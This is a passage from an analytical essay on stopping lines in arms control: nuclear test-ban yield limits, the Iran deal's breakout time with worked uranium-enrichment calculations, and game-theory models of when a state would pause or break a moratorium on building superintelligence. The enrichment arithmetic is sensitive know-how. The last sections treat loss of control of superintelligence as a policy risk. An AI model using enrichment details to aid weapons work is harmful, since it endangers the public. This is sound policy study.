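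The United States wanted to permit yields up to 1.8 kilograms of TNT, Britain about 45 kilograms, Russia 10 tons and France 100 to 300 tons. China officially opposed any threshold, but other negotiators understood that it would want perhaps 500 tons if there had to be one. The American number came from a safety standard, under which a warhead hit by a bullet, for example, must have less than a one-in-a-million chance of yielding more than 1.8 kilograms. The standard was sensible, but it gave the other powers no reason to prefer the same number. According to the Acronym Institute, the other powers suspected that American scientists could learn much about weapon design even from explosions that small.

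Schelling's argument that limits should differ in kind suggests that zero was the only number the five could agree on. But it might not have been adopted, because in 1994 many delegations would have tolerated hydronuclear experiments in return for a quick treaty. They became less patient in May 1995, when the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty made it permanent and set 1996 as the deadline for a test ban. China tested a bomb four days later, and in June France announced up to eight more tests, which led shoppers in several countries to boycott French wine.

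Meanwhile, the Pentagon was pressing for a limit of 500 tons. The physicist Thomas Cochran and his colleague Christopher Paine pointed out that tests of 100 to 200 tons were large enough to help develop new weapons. A panel of scientists told the US government that small tests would do little for the safety of its existing weapons. France accepted a limit of zero on 10 August 1995, and President Clinton did so the next day. Britain, China and Russia followed over the next nine months.

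Much of the pressure therefore came from protesters and angry governments, as one would expect from Tannenwald's account of the nuclear taboo. A limit of zero helped them because they could all demand the same thing, whereas nobody outside the nuclear powers had a reason to campaign for a limit of 45 kilograms.

### What counts as zero

The treaty bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define an explosion. India had proposed wording that covered any release of nuclear energy from compressed nuclear material, which would also have banned some laboratory fusion experiments. Western diplomats rejected it. Yet when Britain accepted a limit of zero, its ambassador said the ban should cover any test explosion that released nuclear energy, "no matter how small".

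The five powers now read the treaty as banning any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). On that reading, the treaty bans hydronuclear experiments but allows subcritical ones, in which explosives compress plutonium but the chain reaction dies out. Some atoms still split, so a literal ban on every release of nuclear energy would forbid these experiments too. The United States held 28 subcritical experiments between 1997 and August 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*.

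Both kinds of experiment can take place underground at old test sites, and outsiders would struggle to tell them apart. The treaty's organisation says its monitoring network can detect explosions of about 500 tons or more. That is about 280,000 times the 1.8 kilograms that the United States once wanted to permit, and happens to match the threshold that the Pentagon failed to get in 1995. National intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller tests at sites they watch closely.

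A state could also muffle a test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that this could make the low-frequency signal 70 times smaller, but thought the method was practical only up to a few kilotons. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA, the agency that maintains American warheads, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to American suspicions about China.

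### The ban under strain

The treaty has 188 signatories but has never entered into force, because it still needs ratification by nine states: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it was matching the American position. Russia remains a signatory and said it would not test unless the United States did.

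At the end of October 2025 President Trump ordered tests of American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, noted that some people thought he meant nuclear explosions and others thought he meant missile tests, and that later statements by senior officials did not settle the question. Trump also accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny, as Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. If "equal" means copying whatever rivals may be doing in secret, the United States could use a disputed explosion of a few tons to justify setting one off openly.

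In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. The Arms Control Association calls the seismic data inconclusive. Inspectors could examine the site if the treaty were in force, but it isn't. In October 2026 American and Chinese officials were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites (Atwood and Winkie, 2026, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*). As of that month, no state had openly resumed explosive testing, and only North Korea had openly conducted any since 1998.

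Zero is the clearest possible limit, but governments still argue about what it means and cannot detect the smallest violations. Its advantage over a limit of 150 kilotons is that the disputed explosions are much smaller. The accusations of the 1980s concerned tests of hundreds of kilotons, large enough to show that a new strategic warhead works. The accusations about Lop Nur concern an explosion perhaps a thousand times smaller, from which a country with dozens of past tests would probably learn much less.

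## Iran: a state held just short of the bomb

In July 2015, Iran made a deal with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States. The deal limited how quickly Iran could get the material for a bomb, rather than limiting explosions as the test-ban treaties do. In the deal's text, the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), Iran reaffirmed that it would never seek nuclear weapons, but the other governments did not rely on this promise. They wanted Iran to stay far enough from a bomb that they would have time to act if its leaders changed their minds.

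They measured the distance as breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium) for one weapon. According to the White House's *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon*, breakout time was two to three months before the deal and at least 12 months after it. Breakout time doesn't include the work of building a bomb from the material, so it understates how long Iran would have needed for a usable weapon.

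For 15 years, the deal barred Iran from enriching uranium above 3.67 per cent or keeping more than 300 kg of enriched uranium, weighed as uranium hexafluoride, the compound fed into centrifuges. For ten years, Iran could install no more than 5,060 centrifuges for enrichment, all IR-1s, its oldest model. It also had to stop enriching uranium at its underground Fordow plant and rebuild a reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium. By the time the deal took effect in January 2016, Iran had given up 98 per cent of its enriched uranium and removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, two-thirds of its total, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

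None of these figures is a focal point. Two people asked to name a limit on centrifuges would not both say 5,060, and the deal's text describes the limits as "mutually determined". The negotiators could have allowed more machines and a smaller stockpile, or the reverse, and still had a breakout time of a year. Inspectors have to check such limits, because nobody can tell from a distance whether a plant holds 5,000 machines or 6,000. The deal let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, monitor Iran's production of uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and key centrifuge parts for 20, which made it harder to supply a secret plant.

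### Why 4 per cent is most of the way

*A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran's nuclear program faces scrutiny* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) explains that enrichment turns natural uranium into material that can sustain a nuclear reaction. Only 0.711 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains such a reaction easily. Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so that the heavier molecules drift outward, leaving a slightly higher share of uranium-235 near the middle. Each centrifuge raises that share very little, so engineers connect many of them in a chain.

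Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while weapons usually need about 90 per cent. A cap of 3.67 per cent therefore sounds very far from a bomb, but the effort of enrichment does not rise in step with the percentage. Engineers measure the effort in units of separative work. They give each kilogram of uranium a value that depends on *x*, the share of uranium-235 in it:

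*V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

The value is zero at 50 per cent, where the two isotopes are evenly mixed, and rises as the uranium gets closer to being purely one or the other. If a plant turns *F* kilograms of feed into *P* kilograms of product and *W* kilograms of waste, the separative work is the value that comes out minus the value that went in:

work = *P* × *V*(product) + *W* × *V*(waste) − *F* × *V*(feed)

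Suppose the feed is natural uranium and the waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235. The values per kilogram are 4.869 for the feed, 5.771 for the waste, 2.924 for uranium at 4 per cent and 1.758 for uranium at 90 per cent. The amount of uranium-235 going in must equal the amount coming out, so each kilogram at 90 per cent takes 218.2 kg of feed and leaves 217.2 kg of waste. The work is 1.758 + 217.2 × 5.771 − 218.2 × 4.869, or about 193 units. A kilogram at 4 per cent takes only 9 kg of feed and about 5.3 units of work.

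A plant needs about 27 kg of the 4 per cent material to make a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium, if the waste from this second stage is at the natural level of 0.711 per cent and goes back into the first stage as feed. Making those 27 kg took 143 of the 193 units of work, or 74 per cent. If the plant instead strips the second-stage waste down to 0.3 per cent, the share falls to 66 per cent. The table uses the first method.

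| Level reached | Uranium needed at that level for 1 kg at 90% | Work already done | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | 30.2 kg | 140 units | 73% |
| 4% | 27.1 kg | 143 units | 74% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 177 units | 92% |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 189 units | 98% |
| 90% | 1 kg | 193 units | 100% |

The second column shows why. Most of the effort goes into removing uranium-238, and by 4 per cent enrichment the plant has already reduced about 218 kg of uranium to 27 kg. After that, the machines have far less material to process.

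This is why the cap on enrichment would not have been enough on its own. If Iran had kept to 3.67 per cent but stored as much uranium as it liked, it could have done nearly three-quarters of the enrichment work for many bombs without breaking a rule. The 300 kg stockpile limit prevented that. Three hundred kilograms of uranium hexafluoride contain about 203 kg of uranium, which would make less than 7 kg at 90 per cent. The IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235, or about 28 kg of weapons-grade uranium, as enough for one bomb, so Iran would have had to make most of the material for a bomb from natural uranium.

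The remaining limit, on centrifuges, determined how long that would take. Enriching enough uranium for one bomb takes about 5,360 units of separative work, and about 940 of those had already been done to produce the permitted stockpile. An IR-1 centrifuge does a little under one unit a year, so the 5,060 permitted machines would have needed about a year to do the other 4,420, which agrees with the official estimate.

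The one-year breakout time was temporary. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* calculated that if Iran obeyed every rule, its breakout time would be about 10 weeks from year 13 of the deal and less than three weeks by year 16. NPR's *Obama: Iran Will Face Longer 'Breakout Time,' Though Not Indefinitely* (2015) reported that President Obama accepted that the longer breakout time would not last.

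### From a year to a week or two

Donald Trump attacked the deal as a candidate in 2016, and in 2018 he withdrew the United States from it and restored sanctions. The other parties did little to make up for what Iran lost, according to CEBRI's *Why Deterrence and Compellence Failed Against Iran*. Iran at first exceeded the limits in small steps. When these did not change US policy, it began enriching uranium to 20 and then 60 per cent in 2021, and it added to its stock of 60 per cent uranium in each of the next three years. A commentary in War on the Rocks suggests that Iran probably hoped to press the United States into returning to the deal or signing a new one. The Biden administration tried and failed to revive the deal.

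In *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, the former US intelligence analyst Eric Brewer (2026) writes that by October 2023 Iran could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb within weeks. In July 2024 Secretary of State Antony Blinken put this breakout time at probably one or two weeks. In *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, Murphy (2026) reports an IAEA estimate that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025. That is enough for ten bombs if enriched further.

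The table shows why the time could shrink so much. Producing a bomb's worth of 90 per cent uranium takes about 42 kg of 60 per cent uranium and only 114 more units of enrichment work. The 5,060 old centrifuges that would have needed a year under the deal could do that in about nine days, plus the time needed to reconnect them. Iran also had newer, faster centrifuges. Brewer points out that Iran could even have used 60 per cent uranium directly in a crude device.

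On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States soon joined. In 12 days they destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be running. Both countries argued that Iran was getting too close to a weapon, although the IAEA said it had no credible sign of a coordinated weapons programme. The bombs did not destroy the uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which Brewer says Iran had put in tunnels too deep for American weapons to reach.

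### Closeness as a bargaining chip

The ability to build a bomb, which political scientists call nuclear latency, can benefit a country even if it never builds one. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, argues that a government can use latency to win concessions only if other governments believe both its threat to pursue a bomb if they refuse its demands and its promise to hold back if they agree. Each technical step towards a bomb makes the threat more believable and the promise less so. Volpe therefore expects a moderate level of latency to work best. In his studies of South Korea, Japan and North Korea, that level was the ability to produce fissile material.

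*Threatening Proliferation* (Volpe, 2018) argues that advancing a nuclear programme further brings diminishing returns, because the government must do more to show that its intentions are harmless and a mature programme tends to continue along its established path. New Books Network's summary of Volpe's 2023 book, *Leveraging Latency*, lists Iran among the cases he used to test the argument.

The 2015 deal fits the theory fairly well. Iran could produce fissile material and had a breakout time of a few months, and it traded most of its uranium and centrifuges for sanctions relief. After 2021 it had far more to trade but got no deal. Volpe would say that Iran had become too capable for anyone to believe its promises. But the United States had withdrawn from the 2015 deal, so Iran also had good reason to doubt American promises, and this alone could have prevented a new deal. We can't tell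 from a single case which mattered more.

Volpe's theory is mainly about using latency to make other governments act, but latency might be more useful for making them hold back. It seemed to work this way for Iran for a few months after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023 and war spread through the region. As Brewer recounts, the United States did not seek a formal censure of Iran at the IAEA's board in November 2023 or March 2024, partly because it feared Iran would respond by expanding its nuclear programme. Militias backed by Iran attacked American forces 19 times in ten days before the United States struck back, at first mostly against minor targets. American officials also wanted to contain the war and keep a chance of wider diplomacy, so they might have held back anyway.

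### Closeness as a target

In April 2024 Iran fired more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel in response to a strike on Iran's consulate in Syria. While Iran waited for Israel to respond, the officer in charge of defending Iran's nuclear sites warned that an attack on them could make Iran rethink its nuclear doctrine, a clear hint that it might build a bomb. Israel then destroyed air defences that guarded a nuclear site but did not attack the site itself. Brewer thinks Iranian officials may have concluded that the threat had worked.

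By October they had almost stopped making such threats, though they had more reason to fear an attack. Israel had crippled Hezbollah, Iran's most capable ally, and late that month it destroyed Iran's best air defences. Meanwhile, Iranian scientists had begun computer modelling, explosives research and metallurgy that could shorten the time needed to turn fissile material into a bomb. American and Israeli intelligence detected the work. American officials did not think it meant Iran had decided to build a bomb, but Brewer calls its expansion a key factor in Israel's decision to attack in June 2025.

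This counts against the more hopeful theories of latency. Brewer tests the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann's argument that latency can deter an attack if a state can produce fissile material, has a great deal at stake and does not have a programme unambiguously meant for weapons. Brewer thinks Iran met all three conditions, and Israel attacked anyway. The statistical evidence is divided. Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach found that states with nuclear latency were less likely to become targets in disputes. Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark found that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence" (abstract reproduced by the Rising Powers Initiative), and they expected it to do Iran more harm than good.

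Brewer concludes that Iran became less secure as its nuclear capability grew. That is true, but Iran was also losing its allies and air defences over the same months, and in January 2025 Trump replaced a president who had urged Israel not to strike nuclear sites. A country with the same uranium and stronger defences might have been safer. Brewer blames the combination of Iran's military weakness and an advanced nuclear programme that worried its enemies and was exposed enough to tempt them to attack.

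Even so, Iran's closeness to a bomb made its intentions matter less. After the attack began, Prime Minister Netanyahu said that Iran could have had a weapon within a year, or perhaps within a few months. A worried government can wait for evidence of a decision to build a weapon if breakout takes a year, but if it takes a week or two, the evidence may arrive after the material is ready. The government then has a reason to strike on the basis of capability alone.

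Some Iranians seem to have decided that stopping short of a bomb was a mistake. According to INSS (2026), an Israeli research institute, Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to Iran's supreme leader, said in October 2025 that if he could return to the 1990s, when he was defence minister, he would support building a bomb. The analyst Michael Eisenstadt, whose argument Iran International summarised, thinks the June strikes could strengthen people who want a bomb. He thinks they could also have the opposite effect, because a country so exposed to sabotage and air strikes may prefer to keep the ability to build a bomb without building one.

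### How long inspectors have

Under the deal, resolving a dispute over access to a suspicious site could take up to 24 days. That would leave other governments about eleven months to respond if breakout takes a year, but if it takes one or two weeks, Iran could have the material before the dispute is resolved. It could also have it before the next meeting of the IAEA's board, which normally meets only once a quarter. When breakout is that short, even a brief interruption of inspections is alarming. After its attack on Israel in April 2024, Iran closed its nuclear sites to inspectors for a day, probably because it feared an Israeli strike, and Brewer notes that other governments could have taken this for an attempt to break out.

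A small secret plant is also more dangerous when a state's uranium is already close to weapons grade. Five hundred hidden IR-1 centrifuges would need about 12 years to produce enough material for a bomb from natural uranium, but only about three months from uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Inspectors who can be fairly sure of finding a plant with 5,000 centrifuges may well miss one with 500.

That problem became worse after the bombing, because Iran has not let inspectors back into the sites that were hit. Before June 2025 the IAEA had access to all of Iran's declared nuclear sites. Since then it has been unable to say where the 60 per cent uranium is. On 12 June 2025 Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing started. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported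 that the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held any nuclear material.

In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again on a larger scale, hoping to bring down the Iranian government, according to Brewer. Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026) reports that a preliminary agreement in June left the nuclear programme to later negotiations. In October Vice President Vance was still demanding a "meaningful" cut in Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. Iran said in November that it could not discuss monitoring while it faced military threats, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026).

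*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors had visited only one nuclear site in the previous quarter, the undamaged power station at Bushehr. The strikes destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges, so at the end of 2026 it probably has far less capacity to enrich uranium than it had before the bombing. But they also ended the inspections that had shown other governments what Iran had, so nobody outside the country can calculate its breakout time with any confidence.

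### What the American withdrawal did

The deal's first and largest failure came in 2018, when the United States left it. Iran was still about a year from having enough material for a bomb. CEBRI, a Brazilian research institute, points out that the deal never had full political support in the United States and did nothing to limit Iran's ambitions in the region. Iran's closeness to a bomb did not cause the withdrawal, so a deal that kept Iran two years away could have ended the same way.

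The long breakout time was useful even after the withdrawal. Iran did not start enriching to 60 per cent until 2021, so the other governments had almost three years to see the deal weakening and try to repair it. They failed, but a long breakout time only gives governments a chance to respond. If Iran had been a week away in 2018, it could have had the material for a bomb before other governments had met to discuss a response.

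The deal also limited only one side's capability, unlike the AI pause that some people have since modelled on it. Iran had to dismantle centrifuges and ship out or dilute uranium, and it needed years to rebuild what it had given up, while the United States could restore sanctions by a presidential decision. Breakout time measured how quickly Iran could leave the deal, and nobody had a similar measure for the United States.

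The withdrawal therefore explains why Iran moved towards 60 per cent enrichment, and Iran's closeness to a bomb helps explain why the dispute that followed ended in bombing. The two causes are partly linked, though. Even if everyone obeyed the rules, Iran was due to come within about ten weeks of a bomb's worth of material around 2028, and critics of the deal treated this as one of its main defects. That prospect may have made the deal easier to abandon while Iran was still further away.

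## A game model of when stopping serves a state's own interest

Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in 2015 because other governments offered to lift sanctions. It had no reason to fear losing control of its own bomb. But if a state builds a superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work, and loses control of it, that state suffers along with everyone else. A government might therefore want to stop even if it cared nothing for other countries. Several researchers have used game theory to work out when it would.

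### Two games that people confuse

The usual argument against a deal is that AI development is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the standard story, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had stayed silent.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, then argue against that view. Two states choose whether to race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches the most competent people at every kind of mental work. If neither races, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Only the order of the numbers matters. A state that expects its rival to hold back prefers 4 to 3, and a state that expects its rival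 to race prefers 2 to 0. Both therefore race, and each gets 2 when it could have had 3.

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that governments worried enough about superintelligence to want a treaty would also see that a few months' delay could leave them behind for good. He said any treaty would then be unstable because breakout is "too easy". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay posted in August 2026, quotes the passage.

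But suppose that racing alone is worth less than 3, because the racer might destroy itself. Then a state does best to hold back if its rival holds back, but may still do best to race if its rival races. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after a story in which two hunters must work together to catch a stag but either can catch a rabbit alone. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call it a trust dilemma. They argue that people want to race because they believe that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival, and that these same beliefs imply that a race would be extremely dangerous.

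Whether an obvious stopping line helps depends on which game the states are in. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two governments could agree about where to stop, and each would still gain by going further. A Stag Hunt has two stable outcomes, one in which both stop and one in which both race, and both sides prefer the first. They then face a coordination problem much like that of Schelling's couple in the department store. An obvious line can help them settle on stopping, and inspectors can show each side that the other has stopped.

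Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the race need not be a Prisoner's Dilemma, partly because the winner might not be able to dominate the loser. Spies could steal the leading system, or a frightened rival could sabotage or bomb the data centres. In one of their revised tables, racing alone is therefore worth only 3, the same as mutual restraint, while racing together is worth 1. This change barely reduces the problem. A state with those payoffs never does worse by racing and does better if its rival races, so the slightest doubt that the rival will hold back would make it race. Their stronger point is that a state's own racing makes its rival more likely to race, which a table of payoffs can't show.

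### A race that can ruin the winner

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad losing control would have to be for a moratorium to serve each state's interest. In its model, two states each choose once whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A state gets 1 if it wins and keeps control of its system, and 1 − *a* if its rival does. The winner's advantage, *a*, is 0 if the loser shares fully in the benefits and 1 if the winner takes everything. If the winner loses control, both states get −*C*.

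In this model, pausing means taking every precaution, which completely removes the risk of losing control. If a racing state wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. Roussel and colleagues chose that figure after looking at surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave disasters of this kind at least a 10 per cent chance. The assumption is reasonable, but nobody has measured the risk.

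Precautions take time, so racing also improves a state's chance of winning. Let *P* be its chance if both states make the same choice, and let *s* be the chance that a racing winner keeps control, here 0.85. The boost from racing is *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ, and a state that races against a pausing rival wins with probability

*P* / (*P* + (1 − *P*)*e*^(−*B*))

Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. In the formulas it acts more like luck, because a larger σ makes a lead or a sprint matter less to who wins. When σ is 0.1, a state that races while an equally capable rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent.

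Roussel and colleagues' key assumption is that both states suffer the loss *C*, whichever one built the system, and that *C* can exceed 1, so losing control can be worse than winning is good. An earlier model, published by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in 2016, did not allow that. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay by the same researchers from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, compares superintelligence with the atomic bomb. A warhead damages the enemy and endangers its owner only through the enemy's response. Manhattan Project scientists understood their weapon well enough to know that it would devastate the target and leave them alive. A superintelligence could be as capable as its makers had hoped and still ruin them.

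The table shows what the formulas give for two equally capable states when the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1. Each figure is the payoff to the state making the choice.

| Cost of losing control (*C*) | Both pause | Race while rival pauses | Pause while rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

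When losing control is as bad as winning is good, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get a payoff of 0.28, when both would get 0.50 if they paused. When losing control is five times as bad as winning is good, the game is a Stag Hunt, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of Trust. Each state then does best by matching its rival, whether the rival pauses or races. When losing control is ten times as bad, each state pauses even if the other races, because joining the race would make a catastrophe even more likely.

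Two conditions separate these cases. If its rival pauses, a state does best to pause when

*C* ≥ [*a*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − *e*^(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1

If its rival races, it does best to pause when

*C* ≥ [*sa*/(1 − *s*)] × (*e*^*B* − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1

For the states in the table, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. A mutual pause is therefore stable once losing control is 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, but it also requires trust until that ratio reaches 8.9. If the loser keeps some of the benefits and *a* falls to 0.7, the lower threshold drops to about 0.8. Doubling σ has nearly the same effect. A moratorium is thus easier to keep when losing the race is bearable and when neither side is confident that a sprint would win.

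For nuclear powers, *a* may be below 1. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a state safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival. Nobody could test such an attack beforehand, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons around or find other ways to deliver them. The loser of an AI race might be much poorer and weaker than the winner but still too dangerous to invade.

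Unequal states can also end up in what Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, where one pauses and the other races. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. For values of *C* between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses whatever its rival does. The laggard races because cutting corners while the leader is careful raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent.

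### How much the model shows

If these payoffs are roughly right, a moratorium can be in a state's interest. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control as damaging, though they don't claim that governments are ready to agree to a moratorium. They cite the 30,000 signatures on a 2023 letter calling for a pause, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the safety institutes that several governments set up afterwards. This evidence shows that more people are worried, but not that any government thinks losing control would be 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good, and the title of the American government's July 2025 AI plan began with *Winning the Race*. Two of the seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter and has called for a ban on superintelligence.

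A more serious difficulty for anyone choosing a stopping line is that, in this model, two states that pause still go on to build superintelligence, though carefully, and one of them wins. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.50 to each of two equal states, even when the winner takes everything. The model also contains no stopping line and no measure of how close a state is to crossing one.

This also makes the leader look more willing to pause than it might be in practice. In the model, a leader that pauses gives up very little because it will probably still win. Under a deal that holds both states below a capability threshold, it would also have to give up winning.

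### When breaking a deal pays

Aarne and Petrie start with a deal already in place and ask whether either side would gain by secretly breaking it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study AI chips fitted with a secure processor that could prove what the chip had been doing or prevent forbidden uses. They set the value of keeping the deal at 1. Let *U* be the value of winning the race that would follow a violation, *w* the violator's chance of winning it, and *d* the chance that the race ends in catastrophe. They count both defeat and catastrophe as 0, so the deal holds if

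*U* × (1 − *d*) × *w* < 1

A state therefore breaks the deal if the better chance of winning outweighs the added risk of catastrophe. If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, the deal holds as long as the violator's chance of winning is below 74 per cent. Aarne and Petrie think few states could expect a chance that high if inspectors detected violations quickly, because the rival would start racing soon afterwards and both would have roughly equal chances. But the threshold is sensitive to the value of winning, and falls to 56 per cent if winning is worth 2.

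The condition also implies that even a state certain to win the race would keep the deal if *d* is greater than 1 − 1/*U*. (The paper misprints this threshold as 1/*U*.) If winning is worth 1.5, the risk must be greater than one in three. Aarne and Petrie admit that this is unrealistic, since a violator with a long enough lead could slow down and use some of it to work on safety, reducing its risk.

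They also acknowledge that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI, although their model treats the two as equally bad. If defeat is less bad than destruction, a violator has less to lose from a race, so a deal is somewhat harder to keep than they calculate.

### Adding the stopping line

Neither model includes the distance between the permitted level of AI and the forbidden one, but a small change to the calculation can add it. The following example is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Keeping the deal is worth *K* to a state. If the state tries to break out, it succeeds with chance *p*, which depends mostly on how far it has to go and how quickly others notice and respond. Success brings superintelligence. The state then loses control with chance *q*, at a cost of *C*, or else keeps control and gets a win worth *W*. A failed attempt is worth 0.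 The deal holds if

*K* ≥ *p* × [(1 − *q*)*W* − *qC*]

Suppose a win is worth 100 and losing control is worth −300. Far below the danger edge, a breakout succeeds one time in ten, and keeping the deal is worth 10. Just below the edge, a breakout succeeds six times in ten, and keeping the deal is worth 15, because the permitted AI is more capable and so brings more benefits. The table shows what breaking the deal is worth.

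| Chance of losing control (*q*) | Far from the edge (*p* = 0.1, *K* = 10) | Near the edge (*p* = 0.6, *K* = 15) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −2 | −12 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 2 | 12 |
| 10% | 6 | **36** |

The deal fails only in the bottom right-hand corner, where breaking it is worth 36 and keeping it is worth 15.

A state close to the threshold is more likely to succeed in a breakout, but this tempts it only if it expects to gain from success. If a win is worth 100 and a loss of control is worth −300, a successful breakout is worth nothing on average when the chance of losing control is 25 per cent (0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 300 = 0). At higher risks, success leaves the state worse off on average, so a better chance of success makes the attempt less attractive. Two governments that both believed the risk was above 25 per cent could stop right at the threshold without either being tempted to cross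 it.

The break-even risk of losing control is *W*/(*W* + *C*), where *W* is the gain from winning and *C* is the harm from losing control. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses the same rule. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 per cent risk is enough to remove the temptation. If it is 99 times as bad, 1 per cent is enough. The break-even risk is 50 per cent or more only if losing control is no worse than winning is good. The essay uses the rule to answer a critic who had claimed that deterrence fails unless the risk of doom is well above 50 per cent.

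Some leaders may think that. In the comments on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, one reader pointed out that superintelligence might let a leader who would otherwise die of old age live almost for ever. If such a leader valued a win at 300 in the example, the break-even risk would rise to 50 per cent. At a 20 per cent risk, breaking out near the edge would be worth 108, more than any plausible benefit from the permitted AI.

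The example also shows how progress in safety can put a deal at risk. Near the edge, the deal holds when a state that builds superintelligence has a 20 per cent chance of losing control, but fails if researchers cut that chance below about 19 per cent. At 20 per cent, no state tries to break out. At 10 per cent, a state does try, and the chance that it succeeds and then loses control rises from zero to 6 per cent, even though each successful breakout is half as dangerous.

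The same thing can happen in the model of Roussel and colleagues. For two equal states with *C* at 2, racing against a pausing rival is worth 0.45 if racing carries a 15 per cent risk, which is less than the 0.50 from a mutual pause. If the risk falls to 5 per cent, racing is worth 0.53 and the pause collapses, even though safer racing is also slower in their model and so gives less of an advantage.

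None of this is a good argument against safety research. If researchers made the risk very small, a breakout would threaten the balance of power far more than human survival, and the parties might decide to end the pause together. The difficult period comes when superintelligence is safe enough that one government might be tempted to build it, but still much too dangerous for the world. Stopping further from the edge would help a deal survive that period. In the example, the deal far from the edge holds even if the chance of losing control falls to zero, because a one-in-ten chance of winning 100 is worth 10, which the state already gets by complying.

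### Fear, inequality and disagreement

The example counts only what a state could gain by breaking the deal, not its fear that the other side will break it first. That fear can be enough to wreck cooperation in a Stag Hunt. Suppose losing to a rival is as bad as winning is good, and a state could remove the danger by breaking out before its rival does. At a 20 per cent risk of losing control, close to the 25 per cent threshold, keeping the deal is worth 15 and breaking it 12. A state that saw just over a 3 per cent chance of its rival attempting a breakout would do better to break out first. At a 30 per cent risk, neither state has anything to gain from a successful breakout, but a state would still break out first if it put the chance of a rival's attempt above about one in four. The claim that nobody gains by breaking the deal at a risk of 25 per cent or more therefore depends on each side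 trusting the other.

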